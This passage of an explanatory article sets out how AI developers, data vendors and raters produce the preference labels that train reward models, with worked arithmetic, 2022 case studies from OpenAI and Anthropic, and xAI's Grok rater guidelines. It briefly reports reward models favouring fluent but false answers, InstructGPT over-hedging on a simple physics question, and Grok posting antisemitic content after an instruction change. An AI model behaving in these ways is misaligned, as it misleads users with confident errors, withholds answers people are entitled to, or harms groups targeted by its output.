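# How vendors, labellers and raters shape the preference data used to train reward models

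## How a preference label is made and what a reward model learns from it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on people's judgements of their answers. A person reads a prompt and two answers to it and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. A developer uses many thousands of these labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score representing how well people would like the answer. The developer then trains the language model, called the policy, to write answers that score highly. Developers use this method because nobody can write down a formula for a good explanation or a kind reply. The practical reason, which Lambert gives in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good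 one.

Developers rely somewhat less on human labels than they did when the method began. Where software can check a result, as in mathematics and code, they now reward the model for passing the check. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on tasks with a checkable result or a written marking scheme as a standard stage. For other tasks, a model can supply the labels instead of a person, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) attributes to the difficulty of scaling up human work. People still judge much of what no program can check. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the chip maker NVIDIA describes an "alignment teacher", a version of its model trained mainly by RLHF to be good at chat, partly on newly collected preference data. The main model then learned from that teacher on 20% of its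 prompts in one training stage and 30% in the next. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) used human comparisons to train a reward model on whether an AI agent leaks sensitive information. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had 16 people compare long research reports so that a model could learn to write marking schemes for them. In the system card for its model Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic reports that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data among the training material but gives no figure for how much of it came from people.

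### Who handles a label

Four parties help produce the preference labels that a reward model learns from. The commissioning firm is the AI developer that orders the data and trains on it. It supplies the prompts, pairs of answers and guidelines, which are written instructions on what counts as a better answer. The vendor is a company that recruits, briefs and pays the raters, turns the firm's order into a queue of tasks, and checks the raters' work. The rater (also called a labeller, annotator or crowdworker) compares the answers and records a choice, often with a note of how strong the preference was and why. The reviewer, which may be a person, a script or both, discards bad work and combines several raters' decisions on the same pair. Review may happen at the vendor, at the firm, or at each in turn.

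Outsiders rarely see this chain. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best public examples. The latest of them involved all four parties. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took prompts from two public collections of real user conversations, generated answers with 17 models and wrote the guidelines. Two vendors supplied the raters: Scale AI for general, scientific and coding questions, and Translated for questions in languages other than English. Over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions took part. Three to five of them independently judged each pair of answers on a scale with three strengths of preference in each direction, and each gave a reason in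 a sentence or two. In review, outlying labels were removed and the rest averaged, which left about 40,000 comparisons.

In a commercial contract, the parties repeat this loop several times. Lambert describes a smaller deal, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks. The firm and vendor spend the first weeks narrowing down what they want, and the firm expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Even a small academic project discards a fair amount of data in review. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want an assistant to use what it remembers about them, dropped 151 of 972 judgements because the pairs were incomplete or the rater had failed an attention check or otherwise behaved oddly.

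In an invented example, a user with high blood pressure asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for a sore back. Answer A is three sentences long. It explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some blood pressure medicines, says that the risk depends on the medicine and the dose, and suggests asking a pharmacist. Answer B fills half a page, with headings, a dosing schedule and advice about taking the tablets with food. It is fluent and confident, but it wrongly states that ibuprofen has no effect on blood pressure. The firm commissioning the labels would want the labeller to choose A, but the choice depends on who the labeller is, what the guidelines tell them to look for and how much time they have.

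### From choices to scores

The label used in training usually contains only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Raters may have used a scale of five or eight steps, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the result to a choice between the two answers before they train the reward model. He also warns that "chosen" only means better than the one alternative on the screen. If both answers about ibuprofen had been wrong, one would still have gone into the data as chosen, unless the interface allowed the rater to reject both.

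The reward model usually starts life as an ordinary language model. Developers remove the last layer, the one that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that returns a single number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, set out the standard way to connect that number to the labels. It is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B. Then

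p(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A has a 73% chance of winning the comparison if its score is 1 point higher, and a 95% chance if its score is 3 points higher.

Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each label, take the probability that the model assigned to the choice the rater actually made. Take its logarithm, average over all the labels and change the sign:

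loss = −(1/N) × Σ log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where N is the number of labels and the sum runs over all of them. The loss is small when chosen answers sit well above rejected ones, and it grows quickly when the model confidently backs an answer that raters turned down.

Suppose 100 raters compare the two ibuprofen answers and 60 pick B. Let d = r(B) − r(A) be B's lead. The average loss on this pair is −[0.6 log sigmoid(d) + 0.4 log sigmoid(−d)]. Setting the derivative to zero gives sigmoid(d) = 0.6, so B ends up with a lead of d = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.673 there, compared with 0.693 when B has no lead. A lead of 2 would raise the loss to 0.927, because the 40 votes for A heavily penalise a lead that large. The size of the score gap therefore measures how lopsided the vote was, and reflects how bad the error about blood pressure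 is only in so far as raters noticed it and voted on it.

A single score has no meaning on its own. Liu and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences between them, and hence the loss, unchanged. For example, scores of 1.00 and 1.41 describe the same vote as scores of 7.00 and 7.41.

In practice, each pair gets only a few labels. Wang and colleagues had three to five per pair, and the typical training prompt in PrivacyAlign had two. The reward model learns its 60/40 splits by pooling labels across similar pairs, so a label on an answer about ibuprofen can affect how the model scores answers about antibiotics. Liu and colleagues show how this works in the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of the answer's features. Fitting the reward model is then a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. If length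 is one of the features and raters tend to choose the longer answer, length gets a positive weight. That weight applies to every answer the model scores, including answers to questions no rater saw.

Some newer reward models don't use the Bradley-Terry formula. A generative reward model writes out its reasoning about the two answers before it scores them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a generative reward model trained in the HelpSteer3 framework. Generative models still have to be trained to match recorded preferences, so if most labellers preferred answer B, either kind of model is trained to prefer B.

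### Random error and a shared lean

Raters get things wrong, and it matters a great deal whether they get them wrong in the same direction.

Some labelling mistakes are random rather than biased towards one kind of answer. Suppose 80% of raters, reading carefully, would prefer answer A to answer B, but one label in ten is reversed because a rater misclicked or lost track. A then receives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 of the labels. Its lead in score falls from 1.39 to 1.05, and collecting more labels will not restore the difference, but A still ranks first. As long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed at random, the answer that most raters actually prefer keeps its majority. More labels make it easier to identify that majority reliably. A single label would put B ahead 26 times in 100, while a majority of eleven labels would do so only about 4 times in 100.

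Raters may reverse more than one label in ten. In Memory-Aware Reward Modeling, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If every rater had a fixed preference and reversed it at random some share of the time, that share would be about 20%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The true rate is probably lower, because a rater who switched to "about the same" in the second session also counted as inconsistent. The estimate is also uncertain because it comes from only ten people. Even if 20% of labels were reversed, A would still have a majority in the example.

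Now suppose 60% of raters would prefer A on a careful reading, but 30% of all raters choose B because it is longer, whichever they would have preferred on a careful reading. Only the other 70% weigh the two answers, and 60% of those choose A, so A receives 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of the labels. The reward model therefore learns to score B, which contains the false claim about blood pressure, about 0.32 higher than A.

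The second case had a slimmer majority and more error than the first, but those differences alone don't explain why the result flipped. If 30% of its labels were reversed at random, A would still get 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. The result flipped because the errors ran in one direction. With a true majority of 60%, this happens when more than one rater in six has the habit, while with a majority of 80% it takes more than three in eight.

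Collecting more labels would make the firm more certain of the wrong order. A sample of 100 would usually put A's share somewhere between 32% and 52%, and about one time in twenty it would show A ahead by chance. A sample of 10,000 would cost a hundred times as much and put the share between 41% and 43%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point that, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them, Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by their Borda count. This eighteenth-century voting rule ranks answers roughly by the share of their comparisons that they win. More data therefore gives a more exact record of what these raters chose, including the effects of their habits. Lambert lists wordiness among the known biases of preference data, and heavy training of the policy against the score can amplify it.

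The arithmetic assumed what raters "truly prefer". A rater who picks B because half a page looks like more effort leaves the same label as one who picks it because she likes detail. In the example, we can call the first rater's choice a lean because answer B contains a checkable falsehood. No such fact exists for a poem or for the right tone in a condolence letter, so somebody has to decide whether a shared tendency is bias or what the firm wanted to learn.

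### What drops out of the record

The reward model could in principle correct for some of this if its training data showed where each label came from. Normally the data leaves out who the rater was, which version of the guidelines applied, how long the rater took and which vendor supplied the label. A pharmacist's careful choice after six minutes therefore has the same weight in the loss as a student's hurried one after twenty seconds. Firms often collect more information than they train on. In the study of research reports mentioned above, raters had to state the main reason for each decision and could add how confident they were. The project used the reasons only for auditing and quality control, and the confidence ratings only to pick out pairs that needed labelling again.

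The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for information about the rater. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of "annotator effects" among the model's assumptions, along with the idea that one number can capture everything people like about an answer, and says these assumptions often fail in practice. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that a probability of 0.6 for answer B is usually read as the chance that a rater drawn at random from the population picks B. On that reading, the randomness comes from differences between raters, and the model averages over them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, and shows that standard training combines its effects into a single score for each answer.

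An analyst cannot always recover the missing facts later. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that when raters differ in type, pairwise choices alone do not reveal the mix of preferences behind them, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary to identify it. For example, a 60/40 vote for B, the longer answer, could come from raters who all lean slightly towards B, or from a group in which 60% always want the longer answer and 40% never do. A firm that wants to tell these apart has to record the rater's identity with each label from the start. The guidelines also decide much of what raters reward, but according to Lambert they normally never leave the lab.

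## What the commissioning firm decides and writes into the instructions

The commissioning firm decides whether a preference that raters share, such as one for long answers, counts as an error. It makes this decision, often without discussing it, when it tells the vendor whom to hire, writes the guidelines and discards labels. All three depend on an earlier decision about whose judgement a label should represent.

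### Whose judgement a label stands for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out three possible answers, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension model, raters stand in for the people who design the system. The designers don't have time to judge tens of thousands of pairs, so they pay others to choose as the designers would. If a designer disagrees with a label, the label is wrong and she can overrule it.

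On the evidence model, raters know something the designers don't, so a designer who disagrees with them has a reason to doubt her own view. Raters may know a fact, as a pharmacist knows how ibuprofen affects blood pressure. Or they may provide evidence of what a community thinks, either because they understand the community well or because together they are a representative sample of it. Coyne distinguishes facts from community views because they call for different raters.

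Under the authority model, raters get to decide because of who they are, whether or not anyone believes they are right. Coyne likens them to a small legislature. He finds it implausible that a single rater has this authority. A group could have it if the firm draws its members randomly or representatively from the population and agrees to be bound by their decisions.

Each choice carries practical consequences for hiring, instructing and checking raters and for merging their labels. In outline, Coyne's recommendations are these:

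| Model | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check | How to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who choose as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Agreement with the designers' own labels, and among raters | One winner per pair; a split vote is mostly noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with expertise in the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement among raters | Usually one winner per pair |
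| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who read the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither kind of agreement | Keep the percentage on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither kind of agreement | Whatever is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

The advice on checking matters most in practice. Two common checks are gold questions, whose answers the designers fix in advance, and agreement among raters. Both reward convergence, which makes sense when there is one right answer. But a firm that wants to know how many people a joke would offend needs to see how raters split, and it loses that information if it dismisses the minority. The HelpSteer3 team treated disagreement as error when it removed outlying labels, which suits extension or a question of fact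 but would be a mistake in a survey of opinion.

Coyne also asks which models a firm can combine. A firm cannot combine extension with authority, because hiring people for agreeing with the designers removes the independence that would give them authority. Extension and evidence usually have different aims, unless the designer wants only to get the facts right or to follow the community, in which case the firm should hire people who are good at that. Evidence and authority combine most easily. For example, people accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because a court picks jurors at random.

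The two ibuprofen answers show why a firm may need more than one model at a time. Whether ibuprofen raises blood pressure is a matter of fact, and Coyne uses a very similar question, about the dosage of a medicine, as his example of where the evidence model belongs. Whether three sentences are better than half a page is a matter of style, and there he leans towards the extension model because the firm owns the product and has a legitimate interest in its style. A rater answers both questions with one click. Coyne would have the firm split the judgement into separate dimensions, each with its own raters, instructions and checks. He accepts that this costs more and that somebody must still decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to style. A single label also reflects some weighting of the two, but the firm never sees what it is.

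### Two pipelines from 2022

Two early projects answered the question in nearly opposite ways and published enough detail to compare.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected labels for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to do what users ask. The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. To screen candidates, researchers had them flag sensitive text and rank model answers, then checked how often the results matched their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on the flagging and the rankings and a score of 6 for the writing, but treated these as soft cutoffs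 and used their judgement to make the final selection.

A contractor ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields up to 36 comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons. When several contractors judged the same comparison, they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. As a test, OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without giving its members the screening test, and kept its labels out of training. Members of that group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

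Anthropic took a much looser approach in the same year. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They recruited experienced US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and looked closely at the roughly 20 most prolific, who had produced about 80% of the data. They kept those who held varied and sophisticated conversations with the model, on the theory that people who write well also judge well, and later added workers from Upwork. They banned a few people for very poor work but did not filter workers on agreement. In a later check of about 320 comparisons, researchers and crowdworkers had picked the same answer about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

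OpenAI's 72.6% is agreement among contractors, while Anthropic's 63% is agreement between crowdworkers and the researchers who employed them, so the difference can't simply be credited to careful screening. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the 320 comparisons behind Anthropic's figure were an unlucky sample. Within OpenAI's own project, the unscreened group agreed more than the screened group, so screening does not seem to have made contractors more consistent with each other. It may still have found people who made the same choices as the researchers, which was its purpose.

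Another Anthropic decision, to run two separate tasks, turned out to matter more than who the workers were. In one task, workers asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* answer, so that a successful attack could continue. The workers followed the instructions, but Bai and colleagues came to believe that this design had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, because the conversations kept getting more harmful and the data contained little about how to behave well under provocation. They advised others to have workers pick the better answer instead.

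### Whether the scheme fits real projects

Coyne uses his three models to diagnose projects as well as plan them, and he names three ways they can go wrong. *Self-defeat* is a clash between parts of the design, as when a firm wants to learn community standards but drops every rater who disagrees with its staff. *Fragmentation* follows from vague instructions. If nobody tells raters whether to apply company policy, the facts or their own values, some will do each, and the labels will mix the three standards. *Misattribution* is a public account that does not match the design. A firm might advertise that independent experts or ordinary people shaped its model while keeping control itself, and so appear to shift part of the blame for the model's behaviour onto them.

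Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension. His main evidence is a passage in which the researchers say they are aligning the model to their own preferences, since they write the instructions and answer the contractors' questions. In the original, that passage is one of four caveats. Just before it, Ouyang and colleagues say they are aligning to the contractors, who disagree on many examples. Just after it, they add the customers whose prompts they used, then concede that those customers were not representative of the people the model would affect. The screening test was mixed too. It asked candidates which groups' sensitivities they could recognise, which is a way of finding evidence about communities. Coyne notes this and lists it as a minor case of self-defeat.

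Coyne classes Anthropic's project as evidence, which fits the firm's stated hope that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. But Anthropic's staff also discussed hard cases with their regular workers on Slack every day, which Coyne counts as diluting the workers' own judgement. The written instructions gave workers even more direction, with sample answers that Anthropic had already marked as good or terrible. Bai and colleagues said they left the terms open because they wanted to test a training method and did not want to define helpfulness, and Coyne's table has no obvious place for a firm that does not much mind what the labels stand for.

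The sorting is also loose because it makes an exception for designers who only want the facts, which almost any firm can claim about itself. OpenAI's 75% threshold could have tested whether candidates shared the researchers' preferences or whether they were competent, and the procedure would look the same either way. Coyne offers Gordon and colleagues' "jury learning" (2022) as a clear case of authority, but it lets the developer choose which groups of raters decide and in what proportion. That fits poorly with his requirement that authority rest on random or representative selection. The sorting scheme is more useful for planning before a firm orders data than for classifying finished projects.

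Coyne's charge of fragmentation is plausible but hard to confirm. He quotes a sentence from OpenAI's guidelines asking for answers to be "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and argues that a contractor could not tell whose idea of these words to apply. But the sentence comes from the guidelines for OpenAI's final evaluations, not its training labels, and about a page of definitions, examples and rules for trade-offs follows it. All 19 contractors who replied to a voluntary survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they had to do. This doesn't refute Coyne, because they may have understood the instructions differently from one another. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that behavioural scientists have long known that people interpret identical questions differently.

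### What the guidelines settle

Guidelines matter most where two good qualities conflict. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data. When they evaluated the finished models, they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since that, Ouyang and colleagues write, "is what we really care about". The reward model was therefore trained on different priorities from those used to evaluate the finished models. The researchers did not put harmlessness first in training because that would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they had not yet worked out which ones it should refuse or how to stop it refusing innocent ones.

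OpenAI's published evaluation guidelines give detailed rules for weighing helpfulness against truthfulness and harmlessness. Contractors should normally prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. They may prefer the more helpful one only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. Long or rambling answers count as less helpful. If a case is still close, contractors should ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. This last rule makes the choice depend partly on the contractor's own taste and partly on OpenAI's idea of the product it wanted to sell.

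Worked examples clarify what a definition leaves open. In one example from Anthropic's instructions, a user wants to know the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. Anthropic told workers that giving an exact price was bad, because the model had no way of knowing it. Saying only that the model could not search the internet was acceptable, and admitting that limit but offering a rough estimate was better. The example shows workers that Anthropic wants the model to be honest about its limits and still attempt an answer, which they could not have learned from the word "honest" alone.

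Guidelines also change during a project. OpenAI's researchers rewrote instructions that proved confusing or inconsistent, and both companies answered raters' questions in shared chat rooms. Each answer is in effect a new rule for the raters who read it, but it doesn't change labels already submitted.

Some instructions fail because raters cannot or will not carry them out. Anthropic told workers to check the model's factual claims and to be very careful not to reward falsehoods. Yet Bai and colleagues did not expect much checking, and they found that workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. One of their tests resembled the ibuprofen example. A user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. The other is fluent and detailed but contains errors, such as the wrong number of electors. The researchers considered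 the first answer better, but their reward models strongly preferred the second. The researchers had written both answers, so the pair may have been unlike anything in the training data. Still, all three of the reward model's most confident mistakes in that test followed the same pattern.

Other instructions may work too well. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused this by telling contractors to reward humility about what the model knew. Contractors would then have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model would have learned to score them higher. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by training a model without the instruction.

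### One comparison under two instructions

Suppose the firm commissioning labels on the ibuprofen question writes the following guideline:

*Choose the answer that does more to help the user with the task. Use accuracy to decide only when both answers are equally helpful.*

Under this rule, the dosing schedule and the advice about food count in favour of answer B. A rater has no reason to look up the claim about blood pressure, so she chooses B. Now suppose the firm had written this instead:

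*On medical questions, check every claim that could affect what the user does. An answer that gets such a claim wrong loses, however complete it is.*

The same rater looks up ibuprofen and blood pressure, finds that B is wrong, and chooses A. Her choice changed because the firm told her to check a different part of the answers, not because her knowledge or taste changed.

Not every rater will respond like this. Under the first guideline, a nurse might spot the error and decide that dangerous advice is unhelpful. Under the second, a hurried rater might skip the check. Suppose 35 out of 100 raters choose A under the first guideline and 80 out of 100 under the second. A reward model that matches these votes exactly will score B higher than A by ln(65/35), or about 0.62, under the first guideline, and A higher than B by ln(80/20), or about 1.39, under the second.

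If the firm switches from the first guideline to the second halfway through and pools the labels, A gets 115 votes out of 200. Its lead is ln(115/85), or about 0.30. This weak preference for the accurate answer matches neither guideline. Because guidelines change during projects, a firm needs to store the guideline's version number with every label. It can then drop or relabel the early batches, or at least find out how much the labels differ between versions.

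### How far wording alone moves a label

The two guidelines above differ in substance. Firms also need to know whether labellers respond differently to two versions that mean much the same thing, but there is little direct evidence from people comparing chatbot answers. Ouyang and colleagues called for research on the effects of different instructions in 2022, and Coyne was still calling for it in 2026. Experiments on related tasks partly answer the question.

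The closest study with human preferences is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), which used a driving game. People saw pairs of short routes and chose the one they preferred. In one version, a route lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. People might prefer a route because it has collected more points so far, or because its driver has made better decisions. The researchers tried to steer people towards a particular standard without changing what they wanted from the game. In one experiment, they changed only the question. People's choices moved towards the intended standard, but the shift was statistically significant only for some standards in some settings.

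In a study that used a driving game with a known score, training people to apply a standard brought their choices much closer to it. The effect disappeared when the researchers asked trained people to apply the standard in a new setting, though they thought the task might have been too tiring. If the same holds for chatbot answers, worked cases about flight prices may do little to help a rater judge an answer about medicines. But rating chatbot answers is very different from playing a driving game with a known score, so the finding is only a reason to test this.

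Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people changed their answers once they believed they were teaching a machine, sometimes overriding their own judgement to instil a norm. These studies are relevant to Coyne's point about framing. The same person may answer "Is this offensive?" and "Should the system be able to produce this?" differently because the second question makes clear what the answer is for.

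*Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) studied a simpler task, judging one text at a time. US workers marked tweets as hateful or offensive using five versions of the task that differed in questionnaire design. The version affected both the share of tweets they marked and the performance of models trained on their labels. The experiment could not separate the possible explanations for these differences.

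Firms that use AI feedback face the same problem, since their guidelines become the prompt for a labelling model. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gave a model several versions of a labelling prompt with the same intended meaning. Rearranging the clauses changed the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Swapping in synonyms changed them by about 3 points, which could have been chance. A firm can infer little from these figures about its human raters, since people may be less sensitive to clause order than language models.

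A shift in labels may not change the final model's overall performance much. *AIR* (2025) had a model label pairs of answers under prompts that differed in whether they included guidance and asked for explanations, and also had it score answers one at a time. It then trained the same small language model on each set of labels. The average over five general tests was 34.0 before this training and between 40.7 and 42.7 after it, so training on any of the sets mattered several times more than how the prompt asked for the labels. Adding guidance to the basic pairwise prompt lowered the average slightly, from 41.7 to 41.2. But a general average would barely change if a model became more careless about medicines or more partisan about elections, which are the kinds of behaviour that guidelines usually aim to control.

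A firm can cheaply measure the effect on its own data by randomly assigning raters to one of two versions of the guidelines and giving both groups the same pairs. If the versions made no difference, the two groups' results would usually be within about 10 percentage points of each other with 200 independent labels per version, and within about 4 points with 1,000. A larger trial could follow the design of *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), an experiment with models as labellers. It kept the definitions fixed, varied the task in 12 ways across the same 3,000 tweets, and repeated each run three times. The repeats show how much the labels change when the wording stays the same.

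### A firm's politics in the guidelines

The firm's interests were explicit at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rather than implied through phrases such as "customer assistant", as in the earlier examples. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'* (February 2025) drew on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees who worked on the chatbot Grok. As with the leaked guidelines of the vendor Surge AI, outsiders know of these documents only because someone passed them on. xAI did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

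xAI required new raters, whom it calls tutors, to read a training document with ten principles for rating Grok's answers. The principles included being unbiased, not following popular narratives uncritically, and not moralising. xAI warned tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", and listed topics for Grok to avoid unless a user raised them, including racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism. The document also covered ordinary matters such as defamation, copyright and personal information.

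The examples were more pointed than the principles. Each showed an answer from Grok and marked it as either a model for Grok or a violation. Grok was supposed to give a firm yes when asked whether white people can experience racism, and the document marked an answer about the effects of racism on marginalised groups as a violation. An answer saying Disney's diversity quota could help representation was also a violation. For a question about whether misgendering people or nuclear war would do more harm, the approved answer called misgendering hurtful but said the scale of the harm was very different. In a separate project on images, tutors saw eight pictures for each prompt and picked at least two of the best matches. Four of the ten example pictures xAI gave them were openly political, including one of kittens with a Trump 2024 sign and one of George Soros in hell.

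Workers disagreed about the training. Four felt it heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, and one worker thought it was designed to filter out left-leaning tutors. Another, who had done similar work elsewhere, called it "very normal". Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, told Business Insider that little is known about how other companies handle such topics, but that xAI seemed to be the largest company actively trying to take a political stance. Otto Kässi, who has studied data annotation, saw a commercial motive, since this approach set Grok apart from every other chatbot.

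In Coyne's terms this is extension, and a clearer case of it than InstructGPT. A tutor might believe that an unbiased answer about racism would mention marginalised groups, but she can see from the worked case that xAI disagrees. This makes fragmentation less likely, because she knows whose view to apply. xAI also uses extension for the kind of question on which Coyne recommends authority. He accepts that a firm may choose its chatbot's tone, but thinks it should seek binding input from the public on political controversies.

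Misattribution arguably applies as well. Musk has said he wants a "maximum truth-seeking AI", which suggests that Grok follows the evidence wherever it leads, but the documents fixed some conclusions in advance. xAI could reply that its designers do want the truth, and that the worked cases correct a bias most raters bring with them. xAI made roughly this argument in the training document, which called wokeness a breeding ground for bias. Coyne's scheme cannot settle that dispute, but it does make clear that xAI is responsible for the resulting labels, not the tutors who followed the document.

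None of this shows how much the tutors changed Grok. The article does not trace any rating through training to an answer, and xAI had quicker ways to change what Grok wrote. One is the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation. A new system prompt takes effect immediately, whereas new labels affect the model only after another round of training.

Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI changed Grok's published instructions and told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. She concludes that its training and the material it draws on probably contributed too. Grok had a similar problem in February, when it blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief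 engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that the chief engineer blamed a single employee.

Comparing Grok's answers from before and after such a date shows the combined effect of the labels, the system prompt, the other training data and any posts in Grok's context. To measure the effect of the tutors' labels alone, xAI would have to train two copies of the model that differed only in those labels, then ask both the same questions under the same system prompt.

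## What the vendor adds when it recruits, briefs and manages raters

A developer that has written its guidelines still needs hundreds of people to apply them, and it usually pays a vendor to find those people and run the work. The vendor profits by delivering labels that the developer accepts, on time and at a cost below what the developer pays. The developer wants labels that will improve its model, and may not know for weeks whether it has them. Often the same decision serves both aims, but when it doesn't, the vendor still has to decide who judges the answers, what they are told about the job and how long they get. The developer may never learn of those decisions.

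### From first contact to last batch

Lambert compares finding a supplier of preference data to buying scarce NVIDIA chips. Good vendors can organise only so many raters at once, so they choose among their customers. He says they favour customers who have large budgets, are influential or might spend a lot later, and that they often discount the first batches so that teams keep buying. A small firm without a reputation may have to wait for its data. It may also get whichever raters the larger clients don't need that week, though only the vendor could confirm that.

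The fine print in a vendor's default contract often forbids the buyer to release the results openly. This helps a vendor that hopes to sell similar work to the next client, and it may be part of why outsiders have so little preference data to examine. Lambert also reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action, and that others advertised customers they had never worked for. If the contract specifies only a number of labels, the vendor can protect its margin by using cheaper raters, so a careful buyer also specifies languages, qualifications and whether the vendor may subcontract.

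Clients must book raters for mathematics or coding weeks ahead, and Lambert compares how Scale AI plans its workforce to how AI labs ration computing time. The vendor wants to keep its raters busy and has little reason to hold a slot open. This fixed schedule is awkward for the client, because preference data works best when the answers come from the model it is about to train, or a closely related one. If that model is two weeks late, the raters may still start on the booked date, and the client has to show them answers from an older model. However carefully they label those answers, they may spend their time on mistakes that the new model no longer makes.

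The firm and the vendor also have to agree on the instructions. The vendor benefits from rules that hundreds of people can apply quickly and a reviewer can check. Verifying that a rater looked up a drug interaction costs much more than verifying that she penalised a missing heading. The second ibuprofen guideline, which told raters to check every claim that could affect what the user does, would be expensive for a vendor working at a fixed price per label. The vendor might ask the firm to soften it, or accept the wording and then set a time limit that makes the checking impossible.

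In the early weeks of Lambert's six-week contract, while the client is still rejecting much of each batch, the vendor wants the rejections to stop. It can explain the guidelines better or drop the raters whose choices the client keeps rejecting. Either should raise acceptance, but dropping raters also narrows the range of judgement in the pool, which would ruin an attempt to learn what a community thinks.

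By week four or five, the firm hopes to see the data improving its model. Lambert warns that a team doing this for the first time may see no improvement and still be required by its contract to keep collecting comparisons from a model it has lost confidence in. He thinks buyers probably spend millions of dollars on labels that are never used in a final model, and he considers this a normal cost of business. He thinks buying data works best as a continuing process, and he points to Llama 2, for which Meta collected data in 14 stages.

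Adding raters to increase volume can change the labels even if the guidelines and the model stay the same. Suppose that in week two, 100 raters compare pairs like the two ibuprofen answers and choose A, the accurate one, 70% of the time. By week five the vendor has added 200 raters through a staffing agency, and the new raters choose A 45% of the time. If everyone does the same amount of work, A's share falls to (70 + 45 + 45)/3, or 53.3%. In a reward model that matched each week's votes exactly, A's reward lead over the other answer would fall from ln(70/30), about 0.85, to ln(53.3/46.7), about 0.13. The firm would see that the labels had changed, but to find out why, it would need to know when each rater joined and through which agency.

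### Who gets into the pool

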